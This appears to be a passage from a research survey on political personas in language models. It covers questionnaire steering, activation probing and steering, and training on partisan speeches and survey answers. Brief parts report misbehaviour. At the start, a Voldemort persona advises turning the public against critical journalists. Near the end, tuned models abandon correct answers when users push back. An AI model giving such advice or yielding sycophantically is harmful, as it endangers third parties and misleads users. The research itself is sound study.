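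In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways, and each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version directly instructed to be Voldemort suggested turning the public against them, while the version that learned the role from examples in the prompt refused to help.

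The split between the model's professed identity and its values was clearest in two personas that other people had discovered. Spiral, a mystical character that a short text can bring out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 out of 1 for identification, yet refused all 40 harmful requests. Thor, an AI character that claims to expose threats to other AIs, also refused all 40. The model gave its name as Thor every time, but Thor scored only 0.51 for identification because the model returned to its assistant role under closer questioning. No persona in the study changed the model's values without also changing its professed identity.

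A model may speak as a politician while arguing for a position the politician opposes. In the Parliament simulation, Llama spoke as a member of Sinn Féin while arguing for a law that the real member had voted against. Personascope can't measure this failure because its value score tracks harm, not political opinion. A persona of the physicist Marie Curie scored near zero for value drift even when the model adopted it fully, and an accurate simulation of a mainstream conservative might too. Most of the scores also come from only eight samples per test, and the results depended heavily on how questions were worded. On one item, a leading question produced the expected behaviour 80% of the time, while an open question never did.

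## Ideology questionnaires and how far a persona moves a model

Most of the personas described so far gave the model a party, a label or a life story and left it to infer what the person believes. In studies using ideology questionnaires, when the prompt spells out an ideology instead, models take positions far from their defaults, including free-market and authoritarian ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that a default leaning prevents a model from taking some political positions. In most of these studies no real group answered the same questions, so they measure how far a persona moves a model but not how well the model matches any real group.

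### The Political Compass Test

The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has been on the web since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It gives two scores from −10 to +10, an economic score that runs from left to right and a social score that runs from libertarian to authoritarian. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias* that the test never went through the checks that academic questionnaires do.

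The test's makers don't publish its scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting weights to the resulting scores. The recovered formula reproduces the official scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Of the statements, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. The economic statements carry more weight to make up for their smaller number. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for a social statement.

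A score that depends on a few heavily weighted answers is noisy. Random answers would give the economic score a standard deviation of about 2.0 points and the social score about 1.2. Both scores would average zero, so a model that ignores the statements would look like a moderate.

Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models in the study, scored close to the centre with every persona. The researchers also calculated each model's *directional agreement*, the share of statements on which its most probable answer points in a given political direction. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50, the level expected by chance, in every condition. Its central scores therefore came from answers with no consistent political direction, not from moderate views. With no persona, the much larger Gemma 3 27B gave left-wing answers to 71% of the economic statements and libertarian answers to 70% of the social ones.

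Giving the same answer every time has a different effect. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, so a fixed answer cancels out. It doesn't cancel out on the social statements, which split 12 to 31. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. To correct for this, the researchers reversed the order of the answers and of their letters, then averaged the results. If an audit uses only one order, a habit of picking the first option can look like a political view.

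In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Grok also looked more moderate overall than it was, because its conservative answers on security and national strength offset its liberal ones on criminal justice and economic systems.

Telling a model to answer as a centrist may soften its answers without moving them to the center. With this instruction, Gemma 3 27B gave fewer "strongly" answers, down from 61% to 21% on the economic statements and from 57% to 26% on the social ones. The direction of its answers hardly changed, at 64% left-wing and 71% libertarian.

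### Adding a label to 200,000 personas

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a short label could change models' results on this test. The researchers took 200,000 short character descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection that a language model had generated from web text. Four small open models answered all 62 statements as each character. The researchers then added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and asked again. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same four models and three much larger ones.

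The table shows how far each label moved the average persona in the 2025 study. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
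| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Every model moved towards the right-authoritarian corner on both axes, and the three large ones moved furthest. On the social axis, the large models moved about three to four times as far with the authoritarian label as with the libertarian one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are also among the models whose ECR and ID personas fitted badly in the European Parliament study, so a general inability to move right can't explain those poor results.

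Bernardelle and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to the left to a ceiling effect. Most of the characters were already left-libertarian before the label was added, so it mostly reinforced answers the model was already giving. The spread of the scores fits this explanation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average distance between a character's score and the centre of the group fell from 1.4 points to 0.7 with the left-libertarian label and rose to 2.3 with the right-authoritarian one. The ceiling may be the position the model associates with the words "left-libertarian". It can't be the edge of the compass, because a character who starts at −4 still has six points of room.

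Three of the four small models moved right on economics when labeled "left-libertarian", and Qwen2.5 7B moved further right with that label than with "right-authoritarian". Bernardelle and colleagues think models of this size can't handle complex economic distinctions. The word "libertarian" may also be part of the problem, since Americans mostly use it for people who want free markets.

The two studies also report conflicting results for the same small models. In the 2024 study, the left-libertarian label moved Mistral 2.18 points left on economics, further than the other label moved it right (1.18), and Zephyr showed the same pattern (1.99 and 1.60). In the 2025 study, both models moved right with either label. Something in the procedure must have caused the difference, so neither result reliably shows how steerable small models are. The three large models had very similar results, though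 two of them are versions of Llama.

### Seven commercial models and twelve ideologies

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* has the best evidence on recent commercial models. In May 2026, its researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max with a different questionnaire, which has 70 statements in the style of the public quiz 8values. Each statement has five possible answers, including a neutral one, and the questionnaire gives scores from 0 to 100 on four axes.

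Each persona was a paragraph of beliefs rather than a label. The 12 personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. The text for "The Hardline Social Authoritarian" begins "Order sanctified, control as salvation." Each model answered all 70 statements ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers across all models.

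The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. Differences between the models explained 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively. A further 8% and 5% came from models responding differently to particular personas.

The researchers acknowledge that the figures are high partly because they wrote the personas to span the whole range. Suppose two models score five points above and five points below their joint average. If one persona puts that average at 10 and another at 90, the variance due to the personas is 40², or 1,600, and the variance due to the models is 5², or 25. The persona then explains 98% of the total. With milder personas that put the average at 40 and 60, it explains 100 out of 125, or 80%, although the models follow instructions just as well. Sakhawat and colleagues traced nearly all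 the variation to the model instead because they changed the wording of the instruction but never the persona.

The low figures for the models are harder to dismiss, because a model that stayed at its default position would have stood out from the other six, and none did. Prompt length doesn't explain the movement. A neutral persona as long as the most extreme ones moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, while the four extreme personas moved it by an average of 37.8. When told it could refuse, DeepSeek did so on five of 420 questions.

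The models also gave the neutral answer far less often when playing a radical left-winger (2% of the time) than with no persona (38%). By default, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6% for Gemini to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max. The default score of a model like Qwen mostly reflects its tendency to avoid taking a position, so it is a poor guide to what the model will say in character.

Stronger wording did not always move a model further. Five of the seven models were less left-wing on economics with the radical left persona than with the next milder one. Training could have limited how far they moved, but the questionnaire might also have caused this result, because a revolutionary may reject a statement that calls for moderate reform.

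### Displacement and distance to target

"Steerable" can mean that a persona moves a model a long way, or that it brings the model close to where it should be. *Displacement* is the distance between the model's default score and its score with a persona. *Distance to target* is the distance between the score with a persona and the position the persona should hold. The two measures can rank the same personas in opposite orders if the default score is off centre.

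For example, in the study that reconstructed the compass scoring, Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, +6.94 with a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. The table uses the ends of the scale, +10 and −10, as the targets.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance to the pole | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market | 9.67 | 3.06 | 76% |
| Marxist | 4.69 | 2.58 | 65% |

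Gemma moved twice as far when steered right as when steered left, but it ended slightly closer to the target when steered left because it started closer to that pole. The last column accounts for this by dividing the displacement by the distance from the model's default position to the pole. The free-market persona did somewhat better on that measure.

The commercial models showed the same reversal. With no persona, six of the seven were on the economic left and all seven on the progressive side. The strongest right-wing persona moved them 52 points on average and the strongest left-wing one 38, but they ended up closer to the target pole with the left-wing persona (7.9 points away, compared with 11.5 for the right-wing one).

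Studies that seem to contradict each other often report different quantities. Bernardelle and colleagues measured how far personas moved models and concluded that models respond more to right-authoritarian prompts. Santurkar and colleagues measured how well models represented different groups once given a persona, and found that personas resolved none of the gaps between groups. Both findings can be true of the same model. In the German questionnaire study, the AfD persona improved ChatGPT-3.5's fit by about twice as much as the Greens persona did, but the AfD still had the worst fit.

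*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024) reports a similar result from comparing models with human data. Telling models to answer as conservatives improved their match with people's emotional and moral reactions much more than telling them to answer as liberals. Yet every instruction-tuned model kept its liberal tendencies under both prompts. The prompts had less effect when the subject was *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling.

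The starting point does not explain every asymmetry. The commercial study also had an axis for government, from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, on which the models' default average was about 56. The hardline authoritarian persona took them to about 6, nearly 90% of the way to its end of the axis. The radical libertarian persona took them to about 85, about two-thirds of the way to the other end. On these questions, the models followed authoritarian instructions more closely, even allowing for where they began. The wording of the personas may have contributed, since the study used only one text for each direction and strength.

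All these calculations treat the end of the scale as the target, which is rarely right for a real group. If the supporters of a free-market party averaged +4 on the compass, Gemma's +6.94 would overshoot that average by almost three points.

### The authoritarian left

One corner of the compass was much harder to reach than the others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a persona for each of the four corners, using both short labels and longer descriptions. The table shows how often the answers leaned in the persona's direction. The averages exclude Gemma 3 1B, whose answers were at chance throughout.

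| Persona | Economic, average of seven models | Social, average | Economic, Gemma 3 27B | Social, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With the authoritarian-left persona, the models gave left-wing answers to about three-quarters of the economic statements, the highest economic figure for any persona. On the social statements they scored 0.48, slightly below chance. The same seven models averaged 0.67 on the social statements with the authoritarian-right persona, so they can give authoritarian answers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), prompts that favoured government power or individual rights also shifted Gemma 3 27B's answers a long way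 in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these prompts in English but not in Romanian or Chinese.

The authoritarian-left persona moved all seven models in the intended social direction relative to their defaults, although the researchers describe it as failing to do so. With no persona, the models gave authoritarian answers to about 37% of the social statements. The authoritarian-left persona raised that figure by about 11 percentage points, to around the midpoint, while the authoritarian-right persona raised it by 30 points.

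Refusals don't explain this. In a version of the test where models wrote an answer before choosing an option, a phrase-based detector found refusals in only 0.04% of the explanations. When Gemma 3 27B played an authoritarian leftist, it rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation and tackling the social causes of crime.

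The compass counts both answers as libertarian, but a committed communist who wanted a one-party state might well give the first. The social axis mixes state power with race, religion, punishment and sex, and left-wing people who want a powerful state don't necessarily share the cultural views of right-wing people who want one. The questionnaire may therefore cause some of the failure. The rest could come from training text that contains few authoritarian leftists, or from later training, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

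The commercial study allows a partial check because it measures views on government separately from views on progress and tradition. A follow-up used personas that combined an economic position with a position on government. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi reached all four corners, including the authoritarian left. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their defaults. Six of the seven models still came 3 to 11 points closer to the two familiar combinations, left with liberty and right with authority, than to the other two. Grok came about equally close to both pairs.

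A second follow-up combined economic views with views on progress or tradition, and all seven models did 6 to 13 points better on the familiar combinations. The questionnaire may again be partly responsible, because some statements count towards more than one axis, which makes certain combinations of scores hard to reach however a model answers.

Personas also affected the models' answers on topics the prompts didn't mention. The authoritarian-right persona in the first follow-up described only views on the economy and government, yet it moved all seven models to the traditional side on society. With the other three personas, including the authoritarian-left one, every model stayed on the progressive side.

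Models evidently represent either side of a dispute more easily than an unusual combination of positions. Liu and colleagues found that models were harder to steer toward personas whose views clash with their label. For political stances, steerability differed significantly between matching and clashing personas in 101 of 140 model-stance pairs. The problem is not specific to the right, since the hardest corner for models in the compass study was on the economic left.

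That may help explain why GUE/NGL personas supported too many proposals in the European Parliament study. The model may have reflected the group's left-wing position but not its opposition to much of European integration. The compass results make this explanation more plausible but don't confirm it, because Llama's tendency to vote FOR would produce the same error.

### Following a description and representing a group

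When a prompt states a persona's beliefs, the model can infer most of the answers from them. If the prompt describes all private wealth as theft, the model needs only to understand the text to reject the claim that the rich pay too much tax. If the prompt gives only the label "member of Identity and Democracy", the model has to know what members of that group think about waste shipments or gene-edited plants. A model that easily answers for the first kind of persona can therefore fail on the second because it lacks this information.

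The commercial models seem to have interpreted the personas competently. The researchers ranked the statements by how much the persona changed each model's answers, then compared the rankings for each pair of models. With the hardline authoritarian persona, the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. For all four ideologies, the correlation rose as the persona's wording became stronger. The models, which came from seven companies, may agree because they learned the same picture of authoritarians, or because the paragraph describing the persona made the right answers obvious.

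Longer descriptions moved the larger Gemma and Qwen models further towards the economic extremes than short labels, while models under 8 billion parameters responded about equally to both. Short labels still worked on the larger models, so these models encode some information about what the ideologies involve. But unlike Marxists, whose doctrine has well-known positions, a party's voters don't all share a doctrine.

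Models differ in how far a persona with no stated beliefs moves them. Löhr and colleagues gave eight models personas such as "a man" or "a person from Canada" and scored their answers to the compass statements from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Changing the persona's ethnicity did not move Llama 4's economic score at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from −0.81 to about −0.20 when told to answer as a white person, a far larger shift than for any other ethnic group. The results don't show which model was closer to real people in these groups. Llama 4's answers may have missed real differences, and Gemini's probably overstated one.

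Bernardelle and colleagues found similar associations in the original PersonaHub characters. Those connected with business scored further right than average, and those connected with history scored further left. Real people may show the same pattern, but the researchers leave a comparison with real test-takers to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model that places historians on the correct side still puts them several points too far out.

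A persona can match a group's score on both axes and still get individual answers wrong. Suppose a group agrees with one right-wing statement and rejects another of equal weight. A persona that does the reverse gets the same score but is wrong about both statements. A compass score could easily hide errors like those in the European Parliament study, where the ID personas exaggerated the group's opposition.

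A persona's effect on questionnaire answers may also not carry over to other tasks. Personas that had moved the Gemma and Qwen models' compass scores by several points had much less effect when the models judged whether posts were hate speech. The average probability of a "hate" label had a standard deviation of no more than 0.13, whether the ideology or the wording of the persona changed.

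## Experiments that change the model's training or internal activity

Comparing prompts can show that a model represents one group worse than another, but not whether its default leaning is the reason, because the model itself stays the same. To test that, researchers have to change the model, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did when they retrained their simulated debaters on Republican answers. Others have trained models on partisan text, altered a model's internal activity while it generates text, or trained a separate model for each political group.

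### Where a leaning can come from

Training text can give a model a political leaning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. One each came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and one each from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. The researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, then gave each model the Political Compass Test. Because RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing answers, they compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

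Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and towards libertarian views, and right-wing text did the reverse. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did (1.60 points compared with 0.64), while news changed its economic score more (0.90 compared with 0.61). Scores from random answers to this test would vary by a point or two, so the smaller shifts may mean little. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not move it to the extremes.

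Feng and colleagues also compared existing models. Those in the BERT family, whose training text included many books, were more socially conservative than the GPT models, which learned mostly from the web. They suggest this is because web text is more liberal than older books, but some of the GPT models had been tuned on feedback, which could also have made them more liberal.

None of these models had to speak for a group, so the study doesn't show whether a political leaning makes personas worse, only that it can affect other tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the versions previously trained on left-wing text were slightly better at detecting it against Black or LGBTQ people. The version trained on right-wing Reddit posts was best at detecting it against white people. For these groups, the gap between the best and worst versions was only about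 two percentage points.

Feedback tuning is the other likely source of a political leaning. The best-known explanation is that models learn the politics of the people who rate their answers. The main evidence is that InstructGPT's raters resembled the groups OpenAI's tuned models fitted best, as Santurkar and colleagues noted, but the raters of the commercial models are unknown. Raters also follow a company's written instructions, which could push a model in a political direction whatever the raters believe.

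A direct test would train the same pretrained model on the judgements of raters with different politics. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came close in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They trained models on pairs of replies where the preferred reply gave the most common survey answer among either Democrats or Republicans, and each version then agreed more with the party whose answers it was trained on. The preferences of a political group can therefore change a model's politics. But all the replies took sides on survey questions, whereas ordinary raters also judge recipes, code and summaries. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, not just pretrained.

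### Political positions inside the model

A model may represent conservatives badly because it learned little about them, or because it learned their views but fails to express them. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, told three small chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians who held office between 2019 and 2021. The prompt gave the politician's name but not their party. Just before the model started the statement, the researchers recorded the activations of its attention heads (1,024 in Llama 2 7B), which pass information between words.

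For each head, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict a politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted the weights on half the politicians and tested the probe on the other half. In each model, the predictions from the best head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was only about 0.15.

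A more flexible, non-linear probe did hardly any better, so Kim and colleagues describe political position as a direction, meaning that the activations for more conservative politicians lie further along roughly a straight line. The same probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which shows that the models had not simply memorised the politicians' scores.

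The researchers then moved the activations along this line while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. They replaced a head's activations *x* with *x* + ασθ, where θ is the probe's weights, σ is the usual spread of the activations, and α sets the size and direction of the push. A positive α pushes the text towards conservative views and a negative α towards liberal ones. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 resulting essays, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people of differing politics.

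With α at 0, all three models leaned liberal. The correlation between α and the slant of the essays was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna, so the push accounted for 15% to 37% of the variation in slant. When α was above 30 or below −30, the text became incoherent or incomplete. The push worked best on immigration and abortion. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that a related technique reliably changed models' political answers in several languages.

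### More information than the answers show

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found that a probe of a model's activations separated Republican from Democratic tweets much better than the model's own answers did. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller Llama in the European Parliament study. Tam gave it 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and asked which party each author belonged to, and 64.4% of its answers were right. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would rank the Republican one further to the right about 94% of the time.

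Comparing two tweets is easier than labelling one, so these percentages exaggerate the gap. Tam also reports that the two parties' average scores on the probe were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would label about 83% of single tweets correctly, still well above 64.4%. But the probe was trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from knowledge the model failed to express.

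Tam then changed the activations in one of the middle layers while the model completed 150 political sentences. When Tam shifted them to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal health insurance. When Tam shifted them to the right, it produced a quotation calling the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed it to Mo Brooks, a real Republican politician. Tam could not trace the quotation. The shifts did not always work as intended. A shift to the right still produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and the model described adding seats to the Supreme Court as a power grab by Donald Trump.

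Removing the partisan direction did not reliably make the model neutral. Its description of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but its sentence about Medicare for All was still conservative and the one about Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that raters' preferences or the training text may have spread a political leaning throughout the model's parameters during training. The removal may also have been incomplete, because one direction may not capture everything partisan in the activations, and later layers may rebuild what was removed from an earlier one.

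Changing a model's activations may work poorly in the layers where personas differ most. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) had three models read statements typical of 14 personas, including a conservative and a liberal. The personas' activations differed strongly only in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the political personas were the most distinct, with 2.1–5.5% of activations uniquely associated with each. Cintas and colleagues did not try to change these activations. Kim and colleagues changed activations in the models they studied, and found that changes to the early and middle layers affected the models' text, but changes from the middle layers to the last had almost no effect.

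### European politicians

Most of this research is about American politics, where a single liberal–conservative scale describes politicians fairly well. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) applied the method to 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using left–right scores calculated from their votes. The table shows the correlation for the best attention head in each model.

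| Politicians | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US, 1999–2001 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US, 2019–2021, names in a spelling task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The models contained much less information about the European politicians than about the American ones. Results for American politicians of the same period were almost as good as for recent ones, so the age of the data can't explain the difference. In the spelling task, the models only had to reverse the letters of an American politician's name, yet the probes still recovered much of the politician's position. Much of the American result therefore seems to come from the models recognising names, and the training text probably mentions the European politicians less often.

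This fits the European Parliament study, in which Llama 3.1 8B rarely mentioned the correct group for ECR and ID members when given only their names. Nourji's prompts also left out parties and groups, so the weak correlations don't show that the models lack information about the groups themselves.

The heads that best predicted American politicians' positions were mostly the same ones that worked best for Europeans, so the models may place European politicians partly on the scale they use for Americans. Nourji tested only the left–right scores, but the same source also scores attitudes to European integration. Those scores would be more useful for explaining the poor fit of GUE/NGL, whose personas were too favourable to EU proposals.

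Even for American politics, a direction that changes how partisan a text sounds may not help a model predict votes. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, Zhang, 2025) found that directions learned from American politicians also worked for detecting bias, but not for simulating voting preferences.

Even small models, then, represent the general positions of American liberals and conservatives, and a researcher can bring these out without a persona. But a direction contains much less information than a set of policies. Steering along it may make a model sound more right-wing, but it doesn't give the model ID's vote on ozone-depleting substances. The ID personas in the vote simulation already opposed too many proposals, so pushing them further to the right would probably have made the fit worse. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions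 in Large Language Models*, argue that a single axis can mix separate political concepts, so they examine several dimensions.

### Training on a group's own words

If a model lacks information about a group, training it on what the group's members say could supply that information. Chalkidis and Brandl fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama Chat for each of five groups in the European Parliament, using speeches from 2009 to 2023. They presented each speech as the answer to a question about the debate's topic. They then gave the copies the "EU and I" questionnaire without mentioning a party and compared the answers with the parties' real ones.

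| Group | Speeches available | Match with the group's positions |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 25,455 | Clearly off |
| S&D | 20,042 | Slightly too critical of the EU |
| ID | 6,970 | Close |
| GUE/NGL | 6,780 | Slightly too favourable to the EU |
| Greens/EFA | 6,398 | Close |

The copies often chose an option that contradicted their explanation, so the researchers also judged the copies' positions from the explanations. For GUE/NGL, only the positions judged this way were a close match. The questionnaire has just 22 statements across seven subjects, so any judgement of closeness is rough.

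The number of speeches doesn't explain the results, since the EPP had almost four times as many as the Greens but the worst match. Chalkidis and Brandl attribute this to the EPP being a "big tent", but they did not test that explanation. One test would be to train a copy of the model on the speeches of a single national party in the EPP and see whether it matched that party better.

The close match for ID matters because its personas had the lowest score in the best run of the vote simulation. A model with a left-leaning default can evidently take far-right positions after training on a few thousand speeches. But the training both taught the model about ID and replaced its default answers, so the result doesn't show which of these changes the personas had needed. Training another copy on neutral summaries of ID's positions would help separate the two, because it would add the information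 without teaching the model to argue for those positions.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, tried to teach models finer distinctions within the American left and right. They trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 towards five positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right". Each model first learned a general left-wing or right-wing position, then a more specific one. The training material included 250,760 statements by 447 politicians, whom the researchers placed on the scale according to which bills they had sponsored together. Other training tasks included completing party manifestos and ranking statements by ideology.

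The trained models represented the five positions significantly better, while naming the ideology in the prompt added only a little. Prompts had a larger effect in the questionnaire studies, where they moved models most of the way across the scale, but those were much larger commercial models and the prompts spelled out a persona's beliefs. The trained models may have learned tone as well as beliefs, because the researchers separate the progressive left from the mainstream left largely by its unwillingness to compromise. Their example of a progressive left position is "Ban fossil fuels immediately", while the mainstream left would phase in renewable energy.

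### Training on survey answers

Speeches and politicians' statements may be a poor guide to what ordinary supporters think. Opinion polls measure those views more directly. Williams and colleagues mention SubPOP, a 2025 project that improved models' performance on survey questions by training them on real responses. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on polls and compared how much this helped different groups.

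The researchers took questions from OpinionQA, rewrote them as messages that a user might send to a chatbot, and had a model write replies arguing for each survey option. For each group, they paired replies giving the group's most common answer with replies giving a different one. The Democratic and Republican versions of the model each learned from 28,170 pairs based on the same 939 questions. Some versions only imitated the preferred replies, while others learned from both replies in each pair through DPO. In a third condition, the researchers did no training and only added a line to the prompt saying that the *user* was, for example, a Republican.

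The next table shows how often a model's preferred reply matched the party's most common answer on about 265 new questions. The figures are averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Party | Default | User's party stated | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 41.6% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 38.2% | 39.1% | 41.7% |

DPO improved the fit by 12.9 points for Democrats but only 6.8 for Republicans, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 points to 11.7. Democrats gained more in all four models. Stating the user's party had little effect on the fit, but it narrowed the gap slightly because the models adapted more to a Republican user than to a Democratic one. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar asymmetry in larger models.

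Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a model against its existing leaning may be harder than training it in the same direction. But their results for men and women show that a better starting fit doesn't always lead to a larger gain. By default, the models matched men slightly better than women, yet DPO improved the fit for women by about three times as much, and the models then matched women better.

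Republicans may also have been harder to match because their answers were more divided, or because their most common answer was often only slightly more common than the next. Zhao and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training models on groups of randomly chosen respondents, which would differ in both ways but not in politics.

The Republican versions learned distinctively Republican positions. On questions where the two parties' most common answers differed, the versions trained on Republican answers with DPO chose the Republican answer 24.6 percentage points more often than the Democratic versions did. The Democratic versions chose the Democratic answer 28.9 points more often than the Republican versions did. By this measure, the training worked almost equally well for both parties.

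Every preferred reply in this method gives the group's most common answer, so if 55% of Republicans support a policy and 45% oppose it, the model learns only to support it. Training on more varied text may not solve this. OpinionGPT, which learned from Reddit posts, was worse than personas at reproducing which opinions go together.

### Whether the trained models agree more with users

Training a model on the answers a group prefers could teach it to please people in general. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the trained models for sycophancy on questions unrelated to the survey. One test used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had decided that each poster was in the wrong, so reassuring the poster was a sign of sycophancy. In two other tests, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, doubted the right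 one, or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?"

The results don't show a general rise in sycophancy. On a 1-to-5 scale of how much they affirmed the author, the Democratic versions trained with DPO averaged 2.93 and the Republican versions 2.66. Compared with the original models, the Democratic score rose in three of the four and the Republican score fell in all four. But when challenged, the Democratic versions changed correct answers to wrong ones on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican versions.

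Some of the apparent sycophancy may instead reflect political views the models learned in training. One author had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital and later got into trouble over his lunch break. The Democratic version excused him and criticised the employer, while the Republican version defended the workplace rules. The closest survey question in the training data asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Most often, Democrats answered yes and Republicans answered no. The models may have applied what they learned from such questions to a new situation, without becoming more or less eager to please.

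The training method had a clearer effect. Across all 13 groups, models trained only to imitate replies lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. The loss was 5.1 points after DPO and 4.1 points for untrained models given a line about the user. DPO also improved the match to a group more than imitation did in 83% of comparisons, so a closer match doesn't have to come with a larger loss of accuracy.

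A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In nine of the 52 versions trained with DPO, the average of the seven measures barely moved even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between groups could be chance.

### Simulating people with pretrained models

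A researcher could use the model from before instruction and feedback tuning instead of retraining a chat model for each group. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from telling an assistant to play a role. Pretraining text comes from hundreds of millions of authors, and in Kang's view later training suppresses much of that variety. In several collections of conversations, Kang found that pretrained models predicted what people would say next better than tuned models did and gave more varied replies.

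Since a pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, Kang gives it a life story to continue. The model first writes many such stories in response to an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then estimates the traits of each story's narrator and matches the stories to real survey respondents. The strength of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If a narrator has a 0.9 chance of being a woman and a 0.6 chance of being over 65, the match with a 70-year-old woman has a strength of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Finally, the model answers the survey as a continuation of the story.

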